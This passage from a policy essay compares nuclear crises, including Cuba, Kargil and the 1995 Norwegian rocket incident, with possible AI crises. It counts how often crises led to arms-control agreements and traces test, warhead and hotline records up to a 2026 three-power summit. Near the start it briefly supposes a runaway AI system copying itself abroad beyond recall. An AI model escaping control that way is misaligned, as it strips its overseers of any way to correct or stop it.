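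Khrushchev could end the danger in Cuba by ordering the missiles removed, so he had something to trade. Moscow could not have offered to withdraw NotPetya after it had spread. Nor could a government withdraw a dangerous open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, after people had copied it around the world. Governments could still agree to warn one another or to prevent the next release, but none could offer to end the crisis in return for a concession.

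An AI crisis could combine features of several of these cases. In Ruhl's scenario of a runaway system built in a third country, the US and Chinese governments would need to talk quickly, as Washington and Moscow did in 1962, and neither would be to blame, as with Ebola. If the system had copied itself abroad, neither could recall it. The missile crisis would then be a reasonable guide to whether the two leaders would want a direct line, but the health regulations would be a better guide to whether their governments would report the next incident.

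## How often nuclear crises led to agreements

People who argue about the missile crisis usually start from the agreements of 1963 and look back for a cause. This risks an error called selection on the outcome. Someone who studies only the crises that ended in agreement will conclude that crises produce agreements, whether or not they do. A fair test needs four counts: crises followed by an agreement, crises not followed by one, quiet periods with an agreement, and quiet periods without one.

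Suppose two rivals sign an agreement in six out of ten two-year periods, whether or not they have just had a crisis. Crises would then have no effect on whether they sign, but a historian who worked back from the agreements would still find a frightening confrontation shortly before many of them.

### Sixteen crises and what followed

The table lists agreements between the same two rivals that limited nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or lowered the risk of war. Time is counted from the end of the crisis, and the last column leaves out agreements signed in the first two years.

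| Crisis and when it ended | Rivals | Within two years | Two to five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin blockade, May 1949 | US–USSR | None | None |
| Taiwan Strait, spring 1955 | US–China | None | None |
| Taiwan Strait, late 1958 | US–China | None | None |
| Berlin, October 1961 | US–USSR | Hotline and Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | None |
| Cuba, November 1962 | US–USSR | Hotline and Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
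| Border clashes, autumn 1969 | USSR–China | None | None |
| Nuclear alert, October 1973 | US–USSR | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, 1976 |
| War scare, November 1983 | US–USSR | Hotline upgrade, 1984 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and INF Treaty, 1987 |
| Brasstacks exercise, early 1987 | India–Pakistan | Non-attack agreement, 1988 | Military hotline, 1990; accords on exercises and airspace, 1991 |
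| Kashmir, spring 1990 | India–Pakistan | Military hotline, 1990; accords on exercises and airspace, 1991 | Chemical weapons declaration, 1992 |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | US–Russia | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Statement on sharing warning data, 1998 |
| Kargil, July 1999 | India–Pakistan | None | Foreign secretaries' hotline, 2004 |
| Military standoff, October 2002 | India–Pakistan | Foreign secretaries' hotline, 2004 | Missile-test notices, 2005; accidents agreement, 2007 |
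| Mumbai attacks, late 2008 | India–Pakistan | None | None |
| Balakot air strikes, early 2019 | India–Pakistan | None | None |
| Four-day conflict, May 2025 | India–Pakistan | None in the first year | Too early to say |

Leaving aside the last row, an agreement followed eight of the fifteen crises within two years and nine within five. The two-year results differ sharply between pairs of rivals. Washington and Moscow signed an agreement after five of their six crises, and India and Pakistan after three of six. Neither superpower signed one with China after the other three. The Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969 were serious. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that the Soviet Union considered a preventive strike on Chinese nuclear sites in the late 1960s. The two governments opened border talks in October 1969 but reached no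 arms agreement.

Some of the crises contributed little to the agreements paired with them. Berlin and Cuba are paired with the same two agreements. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, came out of preparations for a summit in Moscow, and people rarely credit it to the 1973 alert. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began a year before the Norwegian rocket launch.

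### Different lists of crises

Researchers don't agree on which events belong in such a table. The International Crisis Behavior Project, an academic database, lists 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, or about five a year. With a list that long, almost any agreement will come shortly after some crisis.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) adapts the project's definition to require two nuclear-armed states and a disruptive act that makes fighting between them more likely. This would exclude the Berlin blockade and both Taiwan Strait crises, because the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949 and China in 1964. A strict reader would also exclude the rocket incident, which was not a confrontation, and the South Asian crises of 1987 and 1990, when neither country admitted to having nuclear weapons. An agreement followed five of the remaining nine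 crises within two years, almost the same proportion as eight of the original fifteen.

Adding a crisis to the list can change the result as much as removing one. Bell and Macdonald mention the 1970 dispute over a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba, among the crises that scholars typically count. Within two years, Washington and Moscow had signed the accidents agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and SALT. A simple count of agreements would make it the most productive crisis of the Cold War, although the two governments had begun the SALT talks in 1969.

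Bell and Macdonald focus on how crises differ, sorting them by whether either side had reasons to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders could control escalation.

| | Leaders have good control | Leaders have poor control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little reason to strike first** | "Stability-instability": China–India standoff at Doklam, 2017 | "Brinkmanship": Cuba, 1962 |
| **Strong reason to strike first** | "Staircase": Kargil, 1999 | "Firestorm": a possible US–North Korean crisis |

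They don't ask which kinds of crisis lead to agreements, but their evidence suggests why Cuba and Kargil turned out differently. In 1962 official messages took about six hours to deliver, and the Americans needed twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, so a hotline was an obvious remedy. At Kargil, the two armies' operations chiefs already had a hotline, and several other governments were passing messages, so the crisis exposed no similar gap. This explanation is plausible but rests on two cases, and the coding is open to dispute. Green, Long and colleagues (2019) set out an alternative in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*.

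Most research that counts nuclear crises is about who won them. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) tried to analyse every case and argued that the side with the stronger arsenal is more likely to win. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) object that this kind of theory treats unique events as interchangeable data points and leaves out the personalities and miscalculations that decided them. The same objection applies equally to counting how many crises led to agreements.

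### A five-year window catches almost anything

Judging the results for Washington and Moscow requires knowing how often they signed agreements regardless of crises. That rate is the share of dates from the start of 1960 to the end of 1989 with an agreement of the kind in the table in the following two years. The list of agreements has to include those not linked to a crisis, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and SALT II in 1979. The same calculation works for India and Pakistan from the start of 1987 to February 2019.

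| Rivals and agreements counted | Dates followed by an agreement within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| US–USSR, all agreements | 74% | Over 99% |
| US–USSR, limits on weapons only | 61% | 88% |
| India–Pakistan, all agreements | 38% | 57% |

Over thirty years, every date was followed by a US–Soviet agreement within five years, except for about four weeks in the summer of 1979, just after the signing of SALT II. Since agreements followed almost any date, whether or not there was a crisis, the signing of the INF Treaty four years after the war scare of 1983 is by itself almost no evidence that the scare led to it.

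The two-year window is only slightly more informative. Washington and Moscow signed an agreement within two years of all four of their crises in this period, but four random dates would do as well about 30% of the time. India and Pakistan did so after three of their six crises. Chance alone would produce 2.3, and random dates would match or beat three about 40% of the time. These figures treat the crises as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the windows after Berlin and Cuba overlap.

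Because the rivals were signing agreements every year or two, an agreement that followed a crisis is weak evidence that the crisis caused it. The figures don't rule out an effect, since a crisis might have caused one agreement and delayed another, leaving the count unchanged.

### Agreements that no crisis prompted

Three treaties show what the superpowers could agree on without a crisis to prompt them. In the Antarctic Treaty of December 1959, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and allowed one another to inspect every station there. The treaty grew out of scientific cooperation in 1957–58. Preparatory talks began in June 1958, five months before Khrushchev issued the ultimatum that started the Berlin crisis, and the parties signed during that crisis.

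The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967, which prohibits placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon, is a doubtful addition to the agreements credited to the Cuban missile crisis. Although it came within five years of the crisis, it mainly gave legal force to a pledge that both superpowers had already supported at the United Nations in 1963. They also completed it while American forces were fighting an ally of Moscow in Vietnam.

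The Biological Weapons Convention of April 1972 followed a unilateral decision. Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, after advisers told him that such weapons were of little added use to a country that already had nuclear ones.

All three treaties banned things that neither government was relying on, at least openly. Sceptics can fairly argue that the governments' interests explain these agreements without fear playing a part. But the treaties are weaker evidence against the claim that a crisis can lead a government to give up something it wants to keep, because none of them required a government to do so.

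### India and Pakistan

South Asia offers a better comparison than the Cold War because India and Pakistan have had the same dispute over Kashmir throughout, but only some of their crises have led to agreements.

India and Pakistan's oldest nuclear agreement bars them from attacking each other's nuclear sites and requires them to exchange lists of the sites' locations every 1 January. The usual account, as in South Asian Voices' *India-Pakistan Nuclear CBMs*, is that it followed a scare over a possible Indian attack on Kahuta, where Pakistan enriched uranium, and Brasstacks, a huge Indian military exercise in the winter of 1986–87 that led both armies to mobilise.

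Mehmood's dates suggest that the earlier scare led to the agreement. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might bomb its enrichment plants too. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart at a meeting in Vienna that Pakistan would retaliate against nuclear facilities in Mumbai. On 17 December 1985, almost a year before Brasstacks, India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites.

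Negotiators needed three rounds of talks to turn the promise into a text. They settled most of it in the first two, but Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contacts, and India suspected the clause would become a way to introduce inspections. Pakistan gave way in June 1988. Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, who had become Pakistan's prime minister that month, signed the agreement on 31 December.

The agreement did follow a scare, but the scare was the fears of 1982–85 rather than the crisis listed beside it in the table. Those fears have no row because they didn't peak in a single confrontation. Brasstacks may have contributed to a later agreement. In April 1991 the two countries agreed to give advance notice of exercises near the border, which directly addressed the confusion of 1986–87. But they had also just been through the Kashmir crisis of 1990, so the dates don't show which crisis mattered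 more.

In 1999, India and Pakistan reached an agreement before a crisis, not after one. According to the Arms Control Association's *India, Pakistan Agree on Security, Confidence-Building Measures*, their prime ministers met in Lahore that February, nine months after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, and agreed to work on reducing the risk of accidents and misread missile tests. In May, Pakistani soldiers and guerrillas crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, near Kargil. When India's army chief said he might need to open a second front, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee objected that Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line and accepted heavier casualties as a result.

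Fear thus limited the fighting at Kargil, but it didn't help the negotiations. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) concludes that Kargil and the standoff of 2001–02, which followed an attack on India's parliament, prolonged a stalemate in the talks. The talks resumed only in 2004, after a ceasefire in Kashmir. The two governments then agreed on a hotline between their foreign secretaries, three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, and immediate notice of nuclear weapons accidents. The table attributes the hotline to Kargil only because the five-year limit runs from July 1999, when the crisis ended. If the limit ran from May, when the crisis began, the hotline would miss it by a few weeks.

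India and Pakistan agreed on no further nuclear measures in the 17 years to 2024, despite the attacks on Mumbai, the air strikes of 2019 and an accident in March 2022, when India mistakenly fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. India's foreign secretary did not use the hotline to explain the accident. The two countries' agreement on missile tests covers only ballistic missiles, and they did not extend it to cruise missiles afterwards.

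In the conflict of 7–10 May 2025, India and Pakistan crossed earlier limits on how far they would strike and with what weapons, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) cites a shared fear of nuclear war as one reason the two countries have been able to pull back from such crises. A year later, the ceasefire was holding but little else was, according to the headline of the BBC's *One year after India-Pakistan conflict, ceasefire holds*. One analyst told the BBC that Pakistan had benefited strategically from withstanding the first Indian attacks. A government that comes out of a crisis stronger has less reason to seek new limits.

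India and Pakistan reached agreements in the periods when they were also discussing their wider relations. This explains the pattern only partly, because a crisis can itself start or stop such talks. The severity of the crises does not explain it. An agreement followed the Brasstacks crisis, which involved no fighting, but the much more violent crisis of 2025 brought none in its first year.

### The Norwegian rocket and the centre that never opened

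On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the message did not reach the radar operators, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of the incident. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, rated the danger 3 out of 10. He doubted that the alarm had reached Yeltsin and found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene the next day. Russia's army was struggling in Chechnya at the time, and a Moscow newspaper suggested that the Kremlin wanted to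 remind the West of its arsenal.

However dangerous the incident was, the rocket led the two governments to negotiate a centre in Moscow for sharing information about missile launches, according to the Clinton Library's *Joint Data Exchange Center*. The presidents issued a joint statement on the idea in September 1998. Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the memorandum, reproduced in The White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000), on 4 June 2000, five years and four months after the launch. Counting only agreements reached within five years of a crisis would therefore miss the one that officials tied to the rocket, yet even a two-year window would include an unrelated test ban.

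The centre never opened. Three years into the plan, Fox News reported that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment and accept liability for the building work. The Arms Control Association's *Cooperating With Russia on Missile Defense* reports that legal and political disputes kept the centre from becoming fully operational and that the ten-year memorandum expired, although the Clinton Library describes the centre as staffed around the clock.

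### Hidden dangers and comforting lessons

Two close calls on the Soviet side could not have frightened American leaders into an agreement at the time, because leaders can learn only from dangers they know about. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine. Its commander believed he was under attack and ordered his officers to ready a nuclear torpedo, which American officials did not know the submarine carried. In September 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false, as Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts. The public did not hear about it until the 1990s.

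In some crises, only one side realises there is a crisis. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* cites a study that found 109 such crises between 1918 and 1994. The rocket incident of 1995 fits this description, and so, at first, does the war scare of 1983. Americans learned only afterwards that Moscow had been alarmed, so both sides are unlikely to draw the same lesson from such events.

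Leaders who do know about a close call may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2020) argues in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* that leaders have long acknowledged the part luck played in avoiding nuclear war, but scholars have neglected it. His earlier article *The unbearable lightness of luck* examines how people fail to learn from nuclear crises and become overconfident that they can control the next one. Kalanyos is more hopeful, arguing in *What Luck Has to Do With It* that the near misses of 1983 shaped later decisions in both Washington and Moscow.

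Experiments support the worry about overconfidence. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed.

In a second set of studies, people operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on in weather that could disable it. Everyone saw the same data on the risk of failure, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, as the online supplement by Dillon and Tinsley shows. That group more often chose to drive on and felt safer, although its members had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

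A leader can reasonably feel somewhat safer after a near miss. Suppose a leader thinks a certain kind of crisis is equally likely to carry a 5% or a 40% risk of war, an average of 22.5%. If one such crisis passes peacefully, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, raises the chance that the lower figure is right from 50% to 61%, and the average risk falls to 18.5%. A crisis that ends peacefully makes a leader more afraid only if it also reveals something alarming, such as slow messages or an officer who fires without orders.

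A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Kennedy and Khrushchev both described Cuba in the second way. The experiments can't show how often heads of government do so, since the participants faced simulated hazards and had no rival, but they undercut the assumption that a close call automatically makes people more careful.

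### What count would settle the matter

A convincing count would need rules set before anyone saw the results. Researchers would take the crises from an independent list, including near crises, and fix the starting date and the window for counting agreements. They would credit each agreement to only one crisis and compare the periods after crises with quiet periods for the same two rivals.

Researchers would also need many more crises than the six with complete results in the table. Even if a crisis raised the chance of an Indian–Pakistani agreement within two years from 38% to 60%, which would be a large effect, they would need about 40 independent crises to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

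Documents can partly make up for the small number of cases if they show what a government refused before a crisis and accepted afterwards. The test ban meets this standard fairly well, although the quarrel with China may also explain Khrushchev's change of mind. The data exchange centre also meets it well. The non-attack agreement is not evidence that the Brasstacks crisis produced an agreement, since Gandhi and Zia had made their promise before the exercise began. Applying the same test to an AI incident would require a record, made before the incident, of which proposals Washington and Beijing had turned down.

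## Whether the agreements restrained the arms race

A government can sign an agreement after a crisis and keep competing just as hard. Researchers can check whether this happened after the measures that followed the Cuban missile crisis, using sixty years of figures on tests, missiles and warheads.

### Nuclear tests after 1963

Both superpowers kept the central promise of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Neither has carried out a nuclear test in the atmosphere, in space or under water since the treaty took effect in October 1963. But they continued testing underground, at a faster average rate than before the treaty. The figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

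| | Atmosphere, space and under water, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Underground, after 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 494 |

About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests came after the treaty. The United States averaged 18 tests a year through 1963 and 24 a year from 1964 to 1992, when it stopped testing. The Soviet average rose from 15 to 18. The great majority of tests were for developing weapons or studying their effects. The United States had conducted 132 early underground tests and the Soviet Union only 2, which helps explain why Robert McNamara could tell the Senate that the treaty might increase the American lead.

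The treaty ended the largest explosions. In 1961 the Soviet Union set off a bomb of at least 50 megatons over the Arctic. The largest American underground test, in 1971, was about a tenth as powerful. This barely weakened either military, because several smaller warheads do more damage than one huge one.

The UN's scientific committee on radiation has estimated that the average person's annual dose from weapons-test fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and fell to about 0.005 millisieverts by 2000. The peak came in the year of the treaty because debris from earlier tests took months or years to come down from the upper atmosphere.

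The superpowers had already stopped testing in the atmosphere by the end of 1962, so the treaty did not start the decline. But they could easily have resumed, as they did after an earlier pause. Neither side tested in 1959 or 1960, during an informal moratorium. The Soviet Union ended it with 59 tests in 1961, and in 1962 the two countries carried out 175 between them, more than in any other year. The pause that the treaty made legally binding has lasted more than sixty years.

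Some fallout continued. The United Nations notes that underground explosions can release considerable radioactive debris if they vent to the surface. France and China also refused to sign the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and all 23 of China's atmospheric tests came after 1963.

### The Soviet build-up after Cuba

Neither 1963 agreement limited the number of weapons, and the combined American and Soviet stockpile more than doubled over the next quarter century.

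| | 1962 | Peak | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25,540 | 31,255 (1967) | About 3,700 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | About 3,300 | Over 40,700 (1986) | About 4,400 |

The older American figures are official and come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are outside estimates, from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* for 1962 and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) for the peak. The table's 2026 figures are estimates from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* and *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). These estimates exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, about 1,340 in the United States and about 1,020 in Russia.

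The Soviet stockpile grew twelvefold between 1962 and 1986, and some Soviet officials traced the build-up to the Cuban missile crisis. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, described the debate in memoirs excerpted in Time's *Breaking with Moscow*. Military leaders had wanted a long, expensive programme to match the United States, while Khrushchev wanted to spend more on consumers, and the military won after the crisis. Shevchenko wrote that whenever someone objected to the cost, someone else would ask if they remembered Cuba. He recalled Vasily Kuznetsov, a usually calm deputy foreign minister, declaring that Moscow would "never tolerate such humiliation as we suffered in the missile crisis". In a better-known version, Kuznetsov told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again.

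If Shevchenko was right, the crisis that led to the test ban also sped up the arms race. The same leaders could have pursued both, because a government that has just backed down has reason to want fewer confrontations and also more missiles in case there is another one.

The warhead figures give this account only limited support. The Soviet stockpile grew by about 850 warheads in 1962, 920 in 1963 and 980 in 1964, so it was already rising quickly and its growth did not jump after the crisis. The change is easier to see in the missiles that could reach the United States. In October 1962, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Cuban missile crisis*, the Soviet Union had deployed only around 20 of its newer R-16 missiles and six vulnerable launch pads for an older type. Ten years later it had about 1,600 land-based launchers finished or under construction, compared with 1,054 American ones. But the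 Soviet Union had been so far behind that its planners might have wanted parity even without the humiliation.

### The limits of 1972 and multiple warheads

The first limits on missiles moved competition from launchers to warheads, just as the test ban had moved testing underground. The SALT agreement of May 1972 froze the number of each side's silos and submarine launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried.

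By then engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, using what are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. A limit on launchers does not limit the number of missile warheads a country can deliver if the country can put more warheads on each missile.

Between 1970 and 1978 the United States added no launchers, but it put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles.

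| American missiles | Launchers, 1969 and 1978 | Separate targets they could hit, 1969 | Separate targets they could hit, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 1,054 | 1,054 | 2,154 |
| Submarine-based | 656 | 656 | About 5,100 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | About 7,300 |

The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple warheads in the mid-1970s. It eventually had 308 of its heaviest missiles, each with ten warheads. Their silos were all within the limits but held more than 3,000 warheads.

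This change also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker would use its whole force to destroy half of its rival's. If every missile carries ten, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Submarines at sea could still retaliate, so the danger was smaller than this arithmetic suggests.

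The launcher limits did not cause any of this by themselves. The United States had started deploying multiple warheads in 1970, two years before the agreement. Its planners wanted them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but the programme continued even after a treaty signed on the same day as the launcher limits restricted those defences to two sites in each country. The negotiators had discussed banning multiple warheads in 1970. The American proposal required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet proposal banned production and deployment but allowed flight tests, which the United States had nearly finished and the Soviet Union had not begun. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of multiple warheads would be like.

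Defenders of the agreement can point out that it stopped the growth in Soviet silos, and that START (signed in 1991) and New START later limited warheads as well as launchers. But each side added thousands of warheads in the nearly two decades between the agreement and START.

A ban on AI training runs above a set amount of computing power could have the same weakness. Baker notes that the threshold would have to change over time, because better algorithms let developers build an equally dangerous system with less computing power. A fixed threshold would give developers a strong reason to work harder on those algorithms.

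### The hotline in later crises

The hotline was never meant to limit weapons, so it should be judged by whether leaders used it and whether it helped. Historians know of 11 episodes during the Cold War in which one side or the other used it (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). Neither government has published a full list, and scholars have easy access only to the messages of June 1967.

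That month Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, averaging 99 words from Moscow and 167 from Washington. Kosygin began every exchange but one. Johnson began the other on 8 June, to explain American warship movements that Moscow could have taken as hostile. The ships had moved after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. His message is the clearest known case of the hotline doing what its designers intended.

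The hotline did less to prevent the war. The crisis began on 12 May, when Moscow passed Egypt a false report of Israeli troops massing on the Syrian border. Over the next three weeks Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers and closed a strait to Israeli shipping, but neither leader used the hotline until the fighting started. They exchanged letters once in late May, through ordinary diplomatic channels, but settled nothing. On 10 June Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance.

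Johnson told Kosygin at a summit two weeks later that their hotline messages had helped to ease the situation. But Simon and Simon judge the hotline a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, because it is so fast that leaders do not have time to gather the information slower diplomacy would bring.

Later presidents found other uses for the hotline. Richard Nixon used it during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan and the 1973 war in the Middle East, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Jimmy Carter used it in 1979 to condemn the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and in 1980 to warn Moscow against invading Poland, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. Barack Obama used it to protest Russian interference in the 2016 election. A threat sent over the hotline reaches the right person, but it does not calm the crisis.

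Other governments copied the hotline. France and Britain set up lines to Moscow in the 1960s, and China opened lines with Russia and the United States in 1998. A hotline is useful only if both sides answer it. North and South Korea also had one, but the North stopped taking calls in February 2016, after a dispute over a jointly run industrial park, and did not answer again for almost two years.

### Cheap promises or first steps

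The unfavourable reading of this record is that the agreements restricted what each superpower could most easily give up, and both put their effort into whatever was still legal. Even the large cuts at the end of the Cold War owed less to treaties than people often assume. The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 11,511 in 1993, before START came into force in December 1994. Much of that drop followed George H. W. Bush's decision in September 1991 to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. By then the political rivalry that had driven the arms race was ending.

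The test ban ended a practice that was exposing everyone in the world to radiation, and on the favourable view it was worth signing for this alone. Supporters of this view also argue that the early agreements built habits and institutions that made stronger ones possible. Baker found that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements all grew out of weaker ones. International inspections covered research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. The strongest systems have had no known major failures.

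Failures also helped to strengthen the agreements. In the early 1990s inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb while they were checking only the sites it had declared. Governments then gave inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites, and could do so fairly quickly because an inspectorate already existed. But the original system had missed Iraq's programme, which weakens the claim that the first steps were enough.

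The most important later agreement was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under it, five countries kept their nuclear weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. The test ban helped by showing that Washington and Moscow could cooperate on their shared goal of stopping other countries from getting the bomb. China's first test, in October 1964, gave them a new reason to pursue that goal, so the NPT might have come about without the test ban.

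In March 1963 Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Only North Korea has left the NPT, and no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*.

These facts don't prove that the treaty worked, because countries chose whether to join. Suppose 20 countries out of 100 want the bomb, and each has a 10% chance of starting a programme in any year, whether or not it signs. The other 80 never start one. If 15 of the 20 stay out of the treaty, along with five of the other 80, the yearly rate of new programmes will be 7.5% among countries outside the treaty and 0.6% among those inside it. The treaty would look very effective even though it had changed nothing.

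Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in a 2016 study, which CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines in detail. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, based on its circumstances. They then matched members with similar non-members and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The yearly chance of doing so was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. At those rates, about half of the non-members would start a programme within ten years, compared with one in nine members.

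The main objection is that matching accounts only for what researchers can observe. A government that secretly wants the bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't, so two countries that appear similar in the data may have different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would need to be very large to reverse their result. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no significant link. The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

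If the agreements restrained the arms race, they restrained other countries more than they restrained the superpowers. The NPT mainly kept states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and both Washington and Moscow had hoped that the test ban would put pressure on China. The superpowers found it easier to agree on limits for others than to give up their own weapons. This gives much more reason to hope that the United States and China will keep dangerous AI from terrorists or smaller states than that they will restrain each other.

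### New START and the Shenzhen declaration

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Vladimir Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023, and the two sides had stopped exchanging data. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the main limits for another year. The United States declined, and Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called the treaty a "bad deal".

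Russia then said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. Kristensen and colleagues think it has stayed roughly within them. But each country now relies on the other's restraint, with no right to inspect its forces. Many Russian missiles carry fewer warheads than they could hold, so Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% without building new missiles. Loading its bombers would take hours or days, its submarines months and its land-based missiles several years. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported in August 2026 that the two governments were holding no talks on the subject.

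Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump had said that his goal was denuclearisation (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). In the last of their declaration's four points, the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They set no limits on weapons and no date for the talks. Putin said afterwards that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Reuters also reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing.

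China has little reason to accept limits now. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, including retired ones, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. Equal ceilings would let China keep building until it reached them, and it could object to a freeze for the same reason Moscow did in 1964.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in November 1985 (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*), and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT repeated the sentence in January 2022, and the following month Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. In 1985 American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting in Geneva to work out which missiles to limit, whereas the three presidents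 in Shenzhen announced no such negotiations.

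## Expert agreement on nuclear effects and expert disagreement on AI danger

Reagan and Gorbachev could agree in 1985 that nobody would win a nuclear war partly because their scientists agreed on what the bombs would do. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on what AI would do. Some of them think it could kill everyone within ten years, while others put the chance close to zero. But governments have acted without scientific agreement before, as when they signed the 1963 test ban while scientists were still arguing about how much harm fallout did.

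### What experts knew about nuclear weapons in 1962

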